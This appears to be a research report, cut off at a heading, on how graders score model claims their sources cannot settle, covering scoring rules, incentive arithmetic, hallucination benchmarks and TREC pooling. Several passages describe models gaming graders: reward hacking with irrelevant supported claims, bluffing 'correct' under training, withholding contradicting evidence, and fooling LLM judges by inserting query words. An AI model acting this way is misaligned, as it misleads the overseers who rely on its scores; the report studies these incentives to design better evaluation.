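# Grading AI Claims That the Grader's Sources Cannot Settle

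## Claims a grader cannot check, and what it can do with them

Developers of large language models grade what their models write, both to measure accuracy and to train the models. For factual writing, a common method is to split an answer into single claims and check each one against reference material. No reference material is complete, so it will neither confirm nor contradict some claims, and whoever designs the grading has to decide how to score those.

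Suppose a model writes that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani "was born in Tokyo at 21:03 on July 5, 1994." The sentence makes three claims. Published biographies support the date, contradict the place (Ohtani comes from Iwate Prefecture, in northern Japan), and do not mention the time. The time might be right, and a hospital record somewhere may show it, but a checker with a web browser cannot tell. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators this time of birth as a model case of a claim that the evidence leaves open.

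The *grader* is the person or program that does the scoring. A language model in that role is usually called a *judge*. A grader's *sources* are everything it may consult on a claim, such as a supplied document, an answer key, Wikipedia or a page of search results. *Coverage* is the chance that those sources settle a claim, for or against. An *unsettled claim* is a checkable claim that the sources do not settle. It is unsettled only for that grader. A clerk with the hospital's files, for example, could settle the Ohtani claim at once.

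Claims that a grader's sources cannot settle are common. Niwa and colleagues took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected two model answers to each, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators then checked every claim against up to ten web pages from vetted domains. The pages supported 929 claims, refuted 250, and left 559 (29%) open. Only two of the 1,913 claims had no page to check against, so nearly all the open claims had pages that failed to settle them. A claim stayed open only if none of the three annotators found a deciding passage. However, they could not use PDF files or pages behind a login or paywall, so a more thorough search would presumably have settled some of the 559.

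### Truth, support and statements nobody could check

Whether a claim is supported depends on the source it is checked against, but its truth does not. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for support. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". For example, the claim that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out is attributable to a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), because the reader can do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from the test and left source quality to a separate measurement. A claim can therefore be attributable but false, if the source is wrong, or true but unattributable, as a claim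 about the time of Ohtani's birth may be.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes two tests that a grader can apply. A test for *faithfulness* flags an answer if the reference answers don't give enough evidence for at least one of its claims, even if they don't contradict it. A test for *factual correctness* flags an answer only if the reference answers contradict one of its claims or if a specific claim is false. Both tests pass a bare correct answer, and both flag a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added. If a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference answers lack, only the faithfulness test flags it.

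That disagreement over definitions accounts for some of what looks like judge error. Valjakka and colleagues hand-labeled 900 answers for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of automated judges. For most pairings of judge and answering model they tested, instructing the judge to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought its labels closer to the human ones and made false alarms a smaller share of its errors.

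Graders also need to separate unsettled claims from *uncheckable* ones, which no evidence could settle. Niwa and colleagues put value judgments, such as "The government should be more transparent," in a separate category with hypothetical statements, a model's remarks about its own abilities, and comparisons that name no standard. Their example of the last kind is the claim that the Japanese government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students. The claim would be checkable if it gave a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen. About 9% of their claims fell into this category.

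Other statements cannot be checked because nobody can tell what they mean. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" refers to. They pooled examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a language model to screen out ambiguous and unverifiable statements, which removed about 42% of the pool. Better sources would help with unsettled claims but not with unclear ones, so a grader that groups the two together will misjudge how much its sources cover.

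### Labels for missing evidence

The usual vocabulary comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting statements from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators marked each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, using the last for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia would settle. They judged whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim true or false. For example, Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" marked NotEnoughInfo when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two nationalities.

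Recent verifiers still work this way. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) has three small open-weight models answer Support, Contradict or Not Enough Evidence using only the supplied passages. The judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Its instructions say that a compound claim is supported only if the evidence supports all of it, but is refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. *LLMpedia* (2026) has a strict rule that a claim the evidence does not mention is "insufficient", never "refuted".

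A grader that has the label may not use it. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search for evidence and then choose among FEVER's three labels, and found that larger models tended to avoid "not enough info". Some benchmarks discard the label before grading starts. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for factual consistency, counts FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all the others as inconsistent. Seo and colleagues likewise combine contradicted and unsupported statements into one class, "not attributable". This is reasonable for measuring whether sources support a claim, but anyone who later reads the scores as a measure of truth will be counting unsettled claims as errors when no one has found an error in them.

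A claim's absence from a source sometimes counts against the claim. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of a question about whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the complete index for all tracks, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track only, the answer is still unknown. Database researchers call the two readings the closed-world assumption (what is missing is false) and the open-world assumption (what is missing is unknown). The models Min and colleagues tested, from three families, often mistook partial evidence for complete evidence.

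Human grading protocols can produce the same kind of error. Niwa and colleagues marked as supported a claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not made a certain announcement, when none of the collected pages contained one. Ten search results do not cover everything an agency has announced, so the claim is unsettled by Min and colleagues' standard.

Sources can also cover true claims more often than false ones. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, discuss the rumor that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. Newspapers would have reported it if it were true, but nobody had written a denial until fact-checkers took it up. Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 pieces of misinformation. The fact-checkers had evidence that directly contradicted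 the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In most of the others, they traced the claim to its origin and showed that it rested on a misreading, a false assumption or a satirical article. Fact-checkers choose harmful and prominent claims, so the figure may not hold for a language model's everyday mistakes. It is still a reason not to assume that unsettled claims are true as often as settled ones.

Research on text generation has parallel terms for kinds of *hallucination*, the usual word for output that is unfaithful to its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an *intrinsic* hallucination as one that contradicts the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim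 that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article doesn't mention the subject. Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic hallucinations are not always errors.

How often claims that a grader cannot check are wrong depends on the model. The split goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which people examined one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in those summaries were wrong. Such additions can also be right. One model outside the human study correctly added the year 2016, which the article did not contain, to a story about the London mayoral election. The systems in the study were far weaker than current ones, so the percentage should not be applied to current models.

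*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. This report uses the older sense, in which an extrinsic hallucination that someone could check is an unsettled claim for a grader whose only source is the supplied document.

### Four responses, and two answers that change places

A grader can *penalize* an unsettled claim by scoring it as if it were wrong, as FActScore, a well-known factuality measure from 2023, does. It can *abstain* by leaving the claim out of the score, or *defer* to the model by scoring the claim as if it were right. It can also *refer* the claim to a person, tool or model with better sources. Elsewhere in machine learning, "defer" often means handing a case to a human expert, which here counts as referring. The human annotators of Valjakka and colleagues had a mild form of referral, since they started from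 the reference answers and could go to outside sources when those were not enough.

How a grader treats unsettled claims can decide which of two answers wins. Suppose answer A makes ten claims, of which the sources support six, contradict one and leave three unsettled. Answer B makes five claims, of which the sources support four and contradict one. The grader scores each answer on *factual precision*, the share of its claims the grader counts as correct.

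| | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled | Penalize | Abstain | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% (6 of 10) | 86% (6 of 7) | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Answer B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

B wins if the grader penalizes claims it cannot check, and A wins if it abstains or defers. The answers and the evidence are the same in every column, so the ranking depends only on the rule.

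If the grader abstains on answer A's three unsettled claims, the score of 86% describes the whole answer only if those claims are true as often as the seven settled ones. Referring them to a better source removes the need for that assumption. If that source settles all three, A scores 60, 70, 80 or 90%, depending on how many are true, and it beats B only if all three are. The drawback is cost. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three people check it from scratch, which took roughly nine minutes of combined work.

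Their data show how far the rules can diverge on real answers. On the 1,738 checkable claims, a grader that penalizes would put the models' factual precision at 53%, one that abstains at 79%, and one that defers at 86%. Among the checkable claims that directly answered the user's question, 30% were unsettled, the same share as among the supplementary ones.

A gap like that makes a benchmark score harder to interpret, but a careful reader can correct for it by finding out which rule the grader used. The gap matters more in reinforcement learning, which turns a grader's verdict into a *reward*, a number that training pushes the model to increase. Training can therefore reinforce any output the grader scores. Seo and colleagues note that fact verifiers are already used this way. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), for instance, takes a correctness label of 1 or 0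 for each claim in an answer, subtracts 0.6, and adds up the results. Under that formula, answer B above gets a total of 1. Answer A gets 0 if unsettled claims count as wrong, 1.8 if the grader drops them, and 3 if they count as right. If A and B were two attempts at the same question, the first rule would push the model toward B's short list of safe claims, and the other two would push it toward A's longer list.

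Models can learn to raise a reward by means that do not serve its purpose, which is called *reward hacking*. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for training models to be more factual. One of the rewards gave credit for any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained supported claims unrelated to the request. A grader that defers on unsettled claims leaves more room for reward hacking, because a model can then earn credit for details that nobody has checked.

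## What each grading rule rewards

A grader with gaps in its sources can push a model toward silence or fabrication, depending on how it scores the claims it cannot settle. The size of that push is easiest to see by comparison with a grader that has the answer to every question, though even that grader must set a score for "I don't know."

### With a complete answer key

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it earns more on average than declining. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and grew out of a September 2025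 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

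Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could be judged unhelpful and score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

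The usual remedy is to charge for errors, an idea that goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should refuse to answer. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and an error cost *L*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

from giving it. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above some confidence *t*, the grader sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). An error then costs 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (+0.4 or −0.6 per claim) has *L* = 1.5 and a threshold of 60%.

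No single threshold suits every question, because a made-up load limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. When the penalty isn't stated, the right level of caution is also unclear. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question itself, for example that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1, and the model should decline if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

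One experiment tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, compares its two answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered the scores of all four models tested: Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, and Grok 4 from 49% to 36%. Under open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty tried. At a penalty of *L* = 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

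The result for a penalty of zero should be read with caution, because the safeguard then chose the better of the two answers instead of declining, so it could hardly reduce the number of correct answers. Stating the penalty did not make the models well calibrated. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better to decline every question. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that follows stated rules may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

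### AA-Omniscience

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks first. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy, which is the percentage of correct answers, and a net score. The net score is in effect accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so *L* is 1. As of November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

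The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partial or declined. It can therefore be much higher than the share of all questions a model got wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%.

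By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. Carbon therefore led because it held back on many questions it would have got wrong, and its lead depends on the penalty for an error. If the penalty were less than about half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 would be ahead. If it were 3 points, Carbon would score in the mid-40s and Fable 5.1 close to zero.

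A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of those it would get wrong, and a gain in one can come with a loss in the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on an earlier version of the test, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The extra errors canceled out the extra correct answers, so the two models' net scores were level.

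The hallucination rate is a poor target by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Combining the rate with accuracy helps but has a side effect. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 replaced one "I don't know" with a correct answer. Its accuracy would rise, but its errors would be a larger share of its remaining non-correct responses. On the figures above, the two changes almost exactly offset each other, so the index would barely reward the improvement. The net score does not have this problem, because each question adds to it separately.

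When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best model had a net score of 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, the best net score on the same version was 44.

### How scores become behavior

A grading rule can influence a language model's answers even if the model does not work out expected scores before it answers, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, whatever process produced them. Developers also select for high scores when they choose between training data, architectures and algorithms, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so a benchmark can influence a model that never trained on it.

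In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this process in small models. In one task, a model has to say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which the grader checks by running the function. No set of tests can prove a function correct, so the grader defers to the model when it answers "correct" and gives a fixed reward. When the function is buggy, bluffing "correct" is therefore always rewarded, while an honest attempt is rewarded only if the model finds a failing input.

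The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If bluffs score higher on average than attempts, each update makes bluffing more common. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that a model would stay honest if the success rate of its attempts, multiplied by the reward for a confirmed attempt, exceeded the guaranteed reward for a bluff. For example, a model that finds a failing input 70% of the time should stay honest if the reward for a confirmed bug is at least 1.43 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

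They tested the prediction on logic puzzles, two code models, and grade-school math problems. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Most runs that started well below it did, but some that started just below it recovered. In those runs, training made the models better at finding proofs, and the expected reward for honesty overtook the reward for bluffing before honest attempts died out, which is the race the title refers to.

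A control experiment supports that explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so a model gained nothing from writing better proofs. In nine matched pairs of runs that began below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed into bluffing, while five of the checked runs stayed honest and two were undecided. An incentive calculation made before training can therefore be wrong near the threshold, because the model's abilities change as it trains.

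The math problems directly test the rule for penalizing errors. Saying "I don't know" earned a guaranteed score, and the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. By the formula above, answering should give the better expected score as long as the penalty for an error is less than about 2.3. A model trained with a penalty of about 3, slightly above that limit, kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model did not learn to pick out the problems it would get wrong and ended up declining at least 97% of all the problems, including many it could have solved.

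Setting the reward for the honest answer too high also did damage. When the expected reward for a confirmed bug was three times that for a bluff, both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. In models that collapsed into bluffing on the logic puzzles, training changed the reported answers more than the internal information about the right answer. A simple classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart afterward.

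The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps, and many of the measured thresholds are based on one run at each end. The experiments are good evidence that expected payoffs set the direction of training, but weaker evidence about where a large model would end up after training.

### With incomplete sources

Now suppose the grader has only part of the answer key. The calculation below is this report's own. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true, *a* the chance that the grader's sources support it if it is true, and *b* the chance that they contradict it if it is false. A supported claim earns 1, a contradicted claim loses *L*, and leaving the claim out earns 0. Assume for now that the sources are never wrong, so they don't support false claims or contradict true ones.

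A claim then has three possible fates. The sources support it with probability *pa*, contradict it with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, and otherwise leave it unsettled. The three ways of scoring an unsettled claim give different expected scores:

- If the grader penalizes, the claim earns 1 with probability *pa* and costs *L* in every other case. Its expected score is *pa* − (1 − *pa*)*L*, so asserting it pays when *pa* > *L*/(1 + *L*).
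- If the grader abstains, an unsettled claim adds nothing. The expected score is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*bL*, and asserting pays when *p* > *Lb*/(*a* + *Lb*).
- If the grader defers, the claim earns 1 unless the sources contradict it. The expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)*b*(1 + *L*), and asserting pays when (1 − *p*)*b* < 1/(1 + *L*).

With complete sources, *a* and *b* are both 1, and all three conditions reduce to the rule for a full answer key. They differ more as coverage falls. The table gives the confidence above which asserting a claim raises the expected score when *L* = 1. The 68% column uses the share of checkable claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could settle, and assumes equal coverage of true and false claims.

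| Coverage of true claims / false claims | 100% / 100% | 68% / 68% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize | 0.50 | 0.74 | never pays | never pays |
| Abstain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Defer | 0.50 | 0.26 | always pays | always pays |

At 40% coverage, a penalizing grader scores a claim that the model knows to be true +1 four times in ten and −1 six times in ten. The expected score is −0.2, so a model trained by this grader would learn to leave out true things. A deferring grader scores a claim that the model knows to be false −1 four times in ten and +1 six times in ten. The expected score is +0.2, so a model trained by this grader would learn to make things up.

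Penalizing also favors claims about well-documented subjects over claims the model is certain of. Suppose a model is only 70% sure of a claim about a famous person, and the sources would support 90% of true claims about that person. The claim's expected score is +0.26. If the sources would support only 40% of true claims about an obscure person, a true claim about that person has an expected score of −0.2, even when the model is certain of it. Deferring favors the claims that are hardest to refute. A fabrication that the sources would contradict only 10% of the time has an expected score of +0.80. That is almost as high as the +0.82 for a claim that is 90% likely to be true on a subject where the sources would contradict 90% of falsehoods.

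Abstaining does better when the sources are equally good at confirming truths and refuting falsehoods. The threshold then stays where the grader set it, no matter how low the coverage is. But coverage is often unequal. For example, few sources would contradict an invented minute of birth for Shohei Ohtani. If *b* drops to 0.1 while *a* stays at 0.4, asserting raises the expected score at any confidence above 0.2. In effect, the penalty for an error shrinks from *L* to *L* times *b*/*a*, which here is a quarter of what the grader intended.

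Such guesses are likely to be common. Kalai and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, a model fresh from pretraining will have an error rate on facts of a given kind that is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. A grader with ten web pages will probably miss a fact that appears only once in a huge body of text, so the claims a model is most likely to invent are often among the hardest to check.

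When the reward is a sum of points, an abstaining grader never rewards a claim the model knows is false, since such a claim can lose points but can't gain any. At worst, the sources cover nothing on a subject, so every claim about it scores zero and training teaches the model nothing about that subject. A score that divides by the number of settled claims can behave differently, because each settled claim changes the denominator.

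Changing the penalty can correct for incomplete coverage if the coverage is known. At 40% coverage, setting *L* to 0.25 would restore the 0.5 threshold for a penalizing grader, and setting it to 4 would restore it for a deferring grader. If the sources caught only 10% of falsehoods, the deferring grader would need a penalty of 19. But coverage varies by subject, so a penalty that is right for claims about film stars will be wrong for claims about village politics. Measuring coverage also requires knowing the truth about a sample of claims that the ordinary sources could not settle.

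A grader can also fix the incentive by referring a random sample of unsettled claims to a person who can settle them. If a grader with 40% coverage refers one in six unsettled claims and defers on the rest, an AI no longer gains on average by stating known falsehoods. The same share is enough for a grader that penalizes unsettled claims to stop punishing, on average, truths the AI is certain of. Returning the threshold to 0.5 requires referring every unsettled claim, unless the grader also changes the penalty.

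Real sources contain errors, contrary to the assumption above. An outdated page can contradict a true claim, and a careless one can support a false claim. All three rules reward a model for repeating a popular error, and changing how they treat unsettled claims does not fix this.

### The value of finding a source

So far, the model has had no influence over what the grader can see. But many models can now search the web and cite what they find, and the rules differ in how much they reward searching. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true, with *L* = 1 and coverage of 40% as before. If a search would find a supporting source whenever the claim is true, searching raises *a* from 0.4 to 1.

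| | Expected score without a search | With a search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize | −0.28 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Abstain | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Defer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

A penalizing grader gives a model the strongest incentive to look for evidence, because finding a source turns a loss into a gain. (For a model that would otherwise have left the claim out, the gain is 0.80, since it starts from zero.) An abstaining grader gives half as much incentive. A deferring grader gives none, because it already gives full credit for a true claim without a source. The best argument for penalizing is that, although it gives unsourced true claims the lowest score, it also does the most to get them sourced, provided the sources exist.

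The incentives are less desirable for evidence against a claim. If a search turns up a page that contradicts the claim, a grader that penalizes unsettled claims takes off no more points than if the claim had stayed unsettled. Under the other two rules, the model loses points by showing the page, so a model that chooses which documents its grader reads would score better by leaving such pages out, unless the grader also searches independently. Training experiments that base rewards on retrieved documents have to deal with both incentives.

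### When a missing source is bad news

Economists have an argument for treating unsupported claims with suspicion. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The sellers may stay silent, but they can't fake the proof.

Suppose five used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and only the sellers know which is which. If no seller offered proof of a car's value, buyers would offer the average, $3,000. The owners of the two best cars would do better by proving what they have. Buyers would then know that any car without proof was one of the other three, worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car would offer proof too. That would lower the average to $1,500, and the owner of the $2,000 car would do the same. In the end only the worst car would lack proof, so buyers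 would be right to assume that a seller who offers none has the worst car.

By the same reasoning, a grader could assume that a model that cites no source for a claim has none, and score the claim as false. But this reasoning depends on a source existing and being easy to find. If searching takes a lot of effort, a model may leave a true claim unsourced because the reward is too small to justify the search. If no source exists, an honest model can't provide one, and the grader can't tell its true claims from ones another model made up.

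The fewer true claims have sources, the less a grader can infer from a missing source. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. Suppose the model shows a source whenever one exists and no source supports a false claim. If every true claim has a source, only the 100 false claims are unsourced, and the economists' conclusion holds. If 90% of the true claims have sources, 90 true claims and 100 false ones are unsourced, so an unsourced claim is true 47% of the time. If only 40% do, 540 true claims are unsourced, and an unsourced claim is true 84% of the time. A grader that penalizes every unsourced claim would then penalize 540 true claims along with the 100 false ones.

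## Incomplete answer keys in search evaluation and question answering

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced unsettled claims decades before anyone graded language models. To score a search engine, they need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to a query, but a large collection holds far more documents than people can read. They don't know whether the unread documents are relevant. Answer keys for factual questions have similar gaps because they omit some correct answers.

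### Pooling in the TREC evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organized the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) every year since 1992. The organizers provide a document collection and a set of topics, which describe what a searcher wants to know, and research groups submit ranked lists of documents for each topic. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) describes the typical TREC collection at the time as having 50 topics and about 800,000 documents. Judging every document for every topic would have taken about 40 million decisions.

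TREC uses *pooling*, which Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) explain in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*. The organizers merge the top documents from many different systems, typically the first 100 from each, into one pool per topic. Assessors read every document in the pool and mark it relevant or irrelevant. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant, so TREC in effect penalizes unsettled claims. The pools held 1,000 to 2,000 documents per topic, at most about a quarter of 1% of the collection.

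This does little harm to the systems that contributed to the pool, because assessors have read their top results. It can hurt a later system that finds relevant documents no earlier system ranked highly. Suppose the assessors know of three relevant documents on a topic, and two systems return these lists:

| Rank | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | Unjudged |
| 2 | Irrelevant | Relevant |
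| 3 | Relevant | Unjudged |
| 4 | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| 5 | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| 6 | Irrelevant | Relevant |

*Average precision*, a standard measure, is calculated by finding the share of documents that are relevant up to and including each relevant document in the list, then averaging those shares. The older system's shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, for a score of 0.76. The new system's are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6, for a score of 0.50. But if both unjudged documents are relevant and the older system missed them, the average should be taken over five relevant documents. With complete judgments, the new system would score 0.97 and the older one 0.45.

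Early checks suggested that such reversals were rare. A NIST slide on the eighth TREC summarizes two studies that found relevant documents outside the pools. The omissions were spread roughly evenly across systems, and systems that had not contributed to the pool were not at a disadvantage. A common test is to delete the relevant documents that only one group contributed, then rescore that group's systems as if they had never taken part. In the main early collections, scores changed by about 0.5% to 2% on average.

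The 2005 collection, with about a million news articles, was different. One of Buckley's own systems built its queries from words that were common in relevant documents from an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool, about 405 were relevant and had been contributed by no other system. It scored 0.266, but would have scored 0.202 if it had been left out of the pool. Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the topic titles. Most systems ranked documents containing those words first, and a large collection had enough such documents to fill the pool and crowd out relevant ones that used other words.

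If an answer key counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, a relevant document that no one judged can only lower a system's score. Buckley and colleagues therefore argue that published claims of beating earlier TREC results still stand, but that some real improvements may go undetected. Such a key also favors methods that resemble the ones used to build it.

### Scoring only the judged documents

Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called *bpref*, which abstains on unjudged documents. It looks only at whether relevant documents rank above documents that assessors have marked irrelevant. For a topic with *R* known relevant documents,

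bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*/*R*)

The sum runs over the relevant documents, and *n* is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above each one, capped at *R*. A relevant document earns full credit if no judged irrelevant documents rank above it, and no credit if *R* or more do.

In the example, *R* is 3. The older system's relevant documents have zero, one and two irrelevant documents above them, so they score 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the system's bpref is 0.67. The new system's have zero, zero and one, so its bpref is 0.89. The new system now ranks first, as it would with complete judgments.

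Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref on three TREC collections, each with 73 to 124 system runs. They used a variant of bpref that behaves better on topics with only one or two relevant documents. They ranked the runs using all the judgments, then deleted judgments at random until as few as 1% were left, ranking the runs again at each step. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, and treated values above 0.9 as equivalent. Rankings by average precision changed sooner than rankings by bpref, which stayed equivalent to the original until only half the judgments were left in the noisiest collection and only a quarter in another.

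Random deletion is a favorable test for a measure that abstains, because it removes relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rate. Buckley and Voorhees say that bpref is valid if relevant and irrelevant documents at a given rank are equally likely to be in the pool. Any grader that abstains depends on this equal-coverage condition. They warn that an unusual system might break it by retrieving many irrelevant documents that no one has judged, and bpref would then score that system too high. In the example, if assessors read the two unjudged documents and found them irrelevant, the new system's bpref would fall from 0.89 to 0.33.

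Gaps in real judgments are often uneven, as the 2005 collection showed. When they favor some systems over others, dropping unjudged documents is not necessarily better than counting them as irrelevant. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) tried to build an unbiased set of judgments automatically from the biased one. Their method gave more accurate evaluations than bpref and other approaches, especially when assessors had judged many documents but the pool was strongly biased against some systems.

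### Language models as assessors

Language models can now judge the documents that assessors never read, and *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to combine model judgments with pooling. In principle this is referral, and it is cheap enough to cover every unjudged document. But the model may not apply the same standard as the human assessors.

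*Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of language models to fill gaps in human relevance judgments for conversational search. When a model filled only the gaps, the resulting system rankings agreed less well with human rankings than when it judged the whole pool. New systems gained or lost an advantage depending on the model, and the effect grew with the size of the gaps. A mixed key grades old systems by the assessors' standard and new systems largely by the model's, so a model slightly more lenient than the assessors gives every new system an advantage.

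*LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) showed that many models will also label an irrelevant passage as relevant if someone inserts the words of the query. The 2005 TREC pools were already biased toward documents that repeat the topic's words, so a model with the same bias would fill the gaps in the relevance judgments without correcting it.

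Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz object that evaluation by language models can become circular. Search systems also use language models to sort results, and *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) uses such sorting models as judges. A developer could build the judge into the search system and get a high score whether or not searchers would find the results useful. Clarke and Dietz submitted an entry of this kind to show how easily it could inflate a score.

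### Correct answers that the key leaves out

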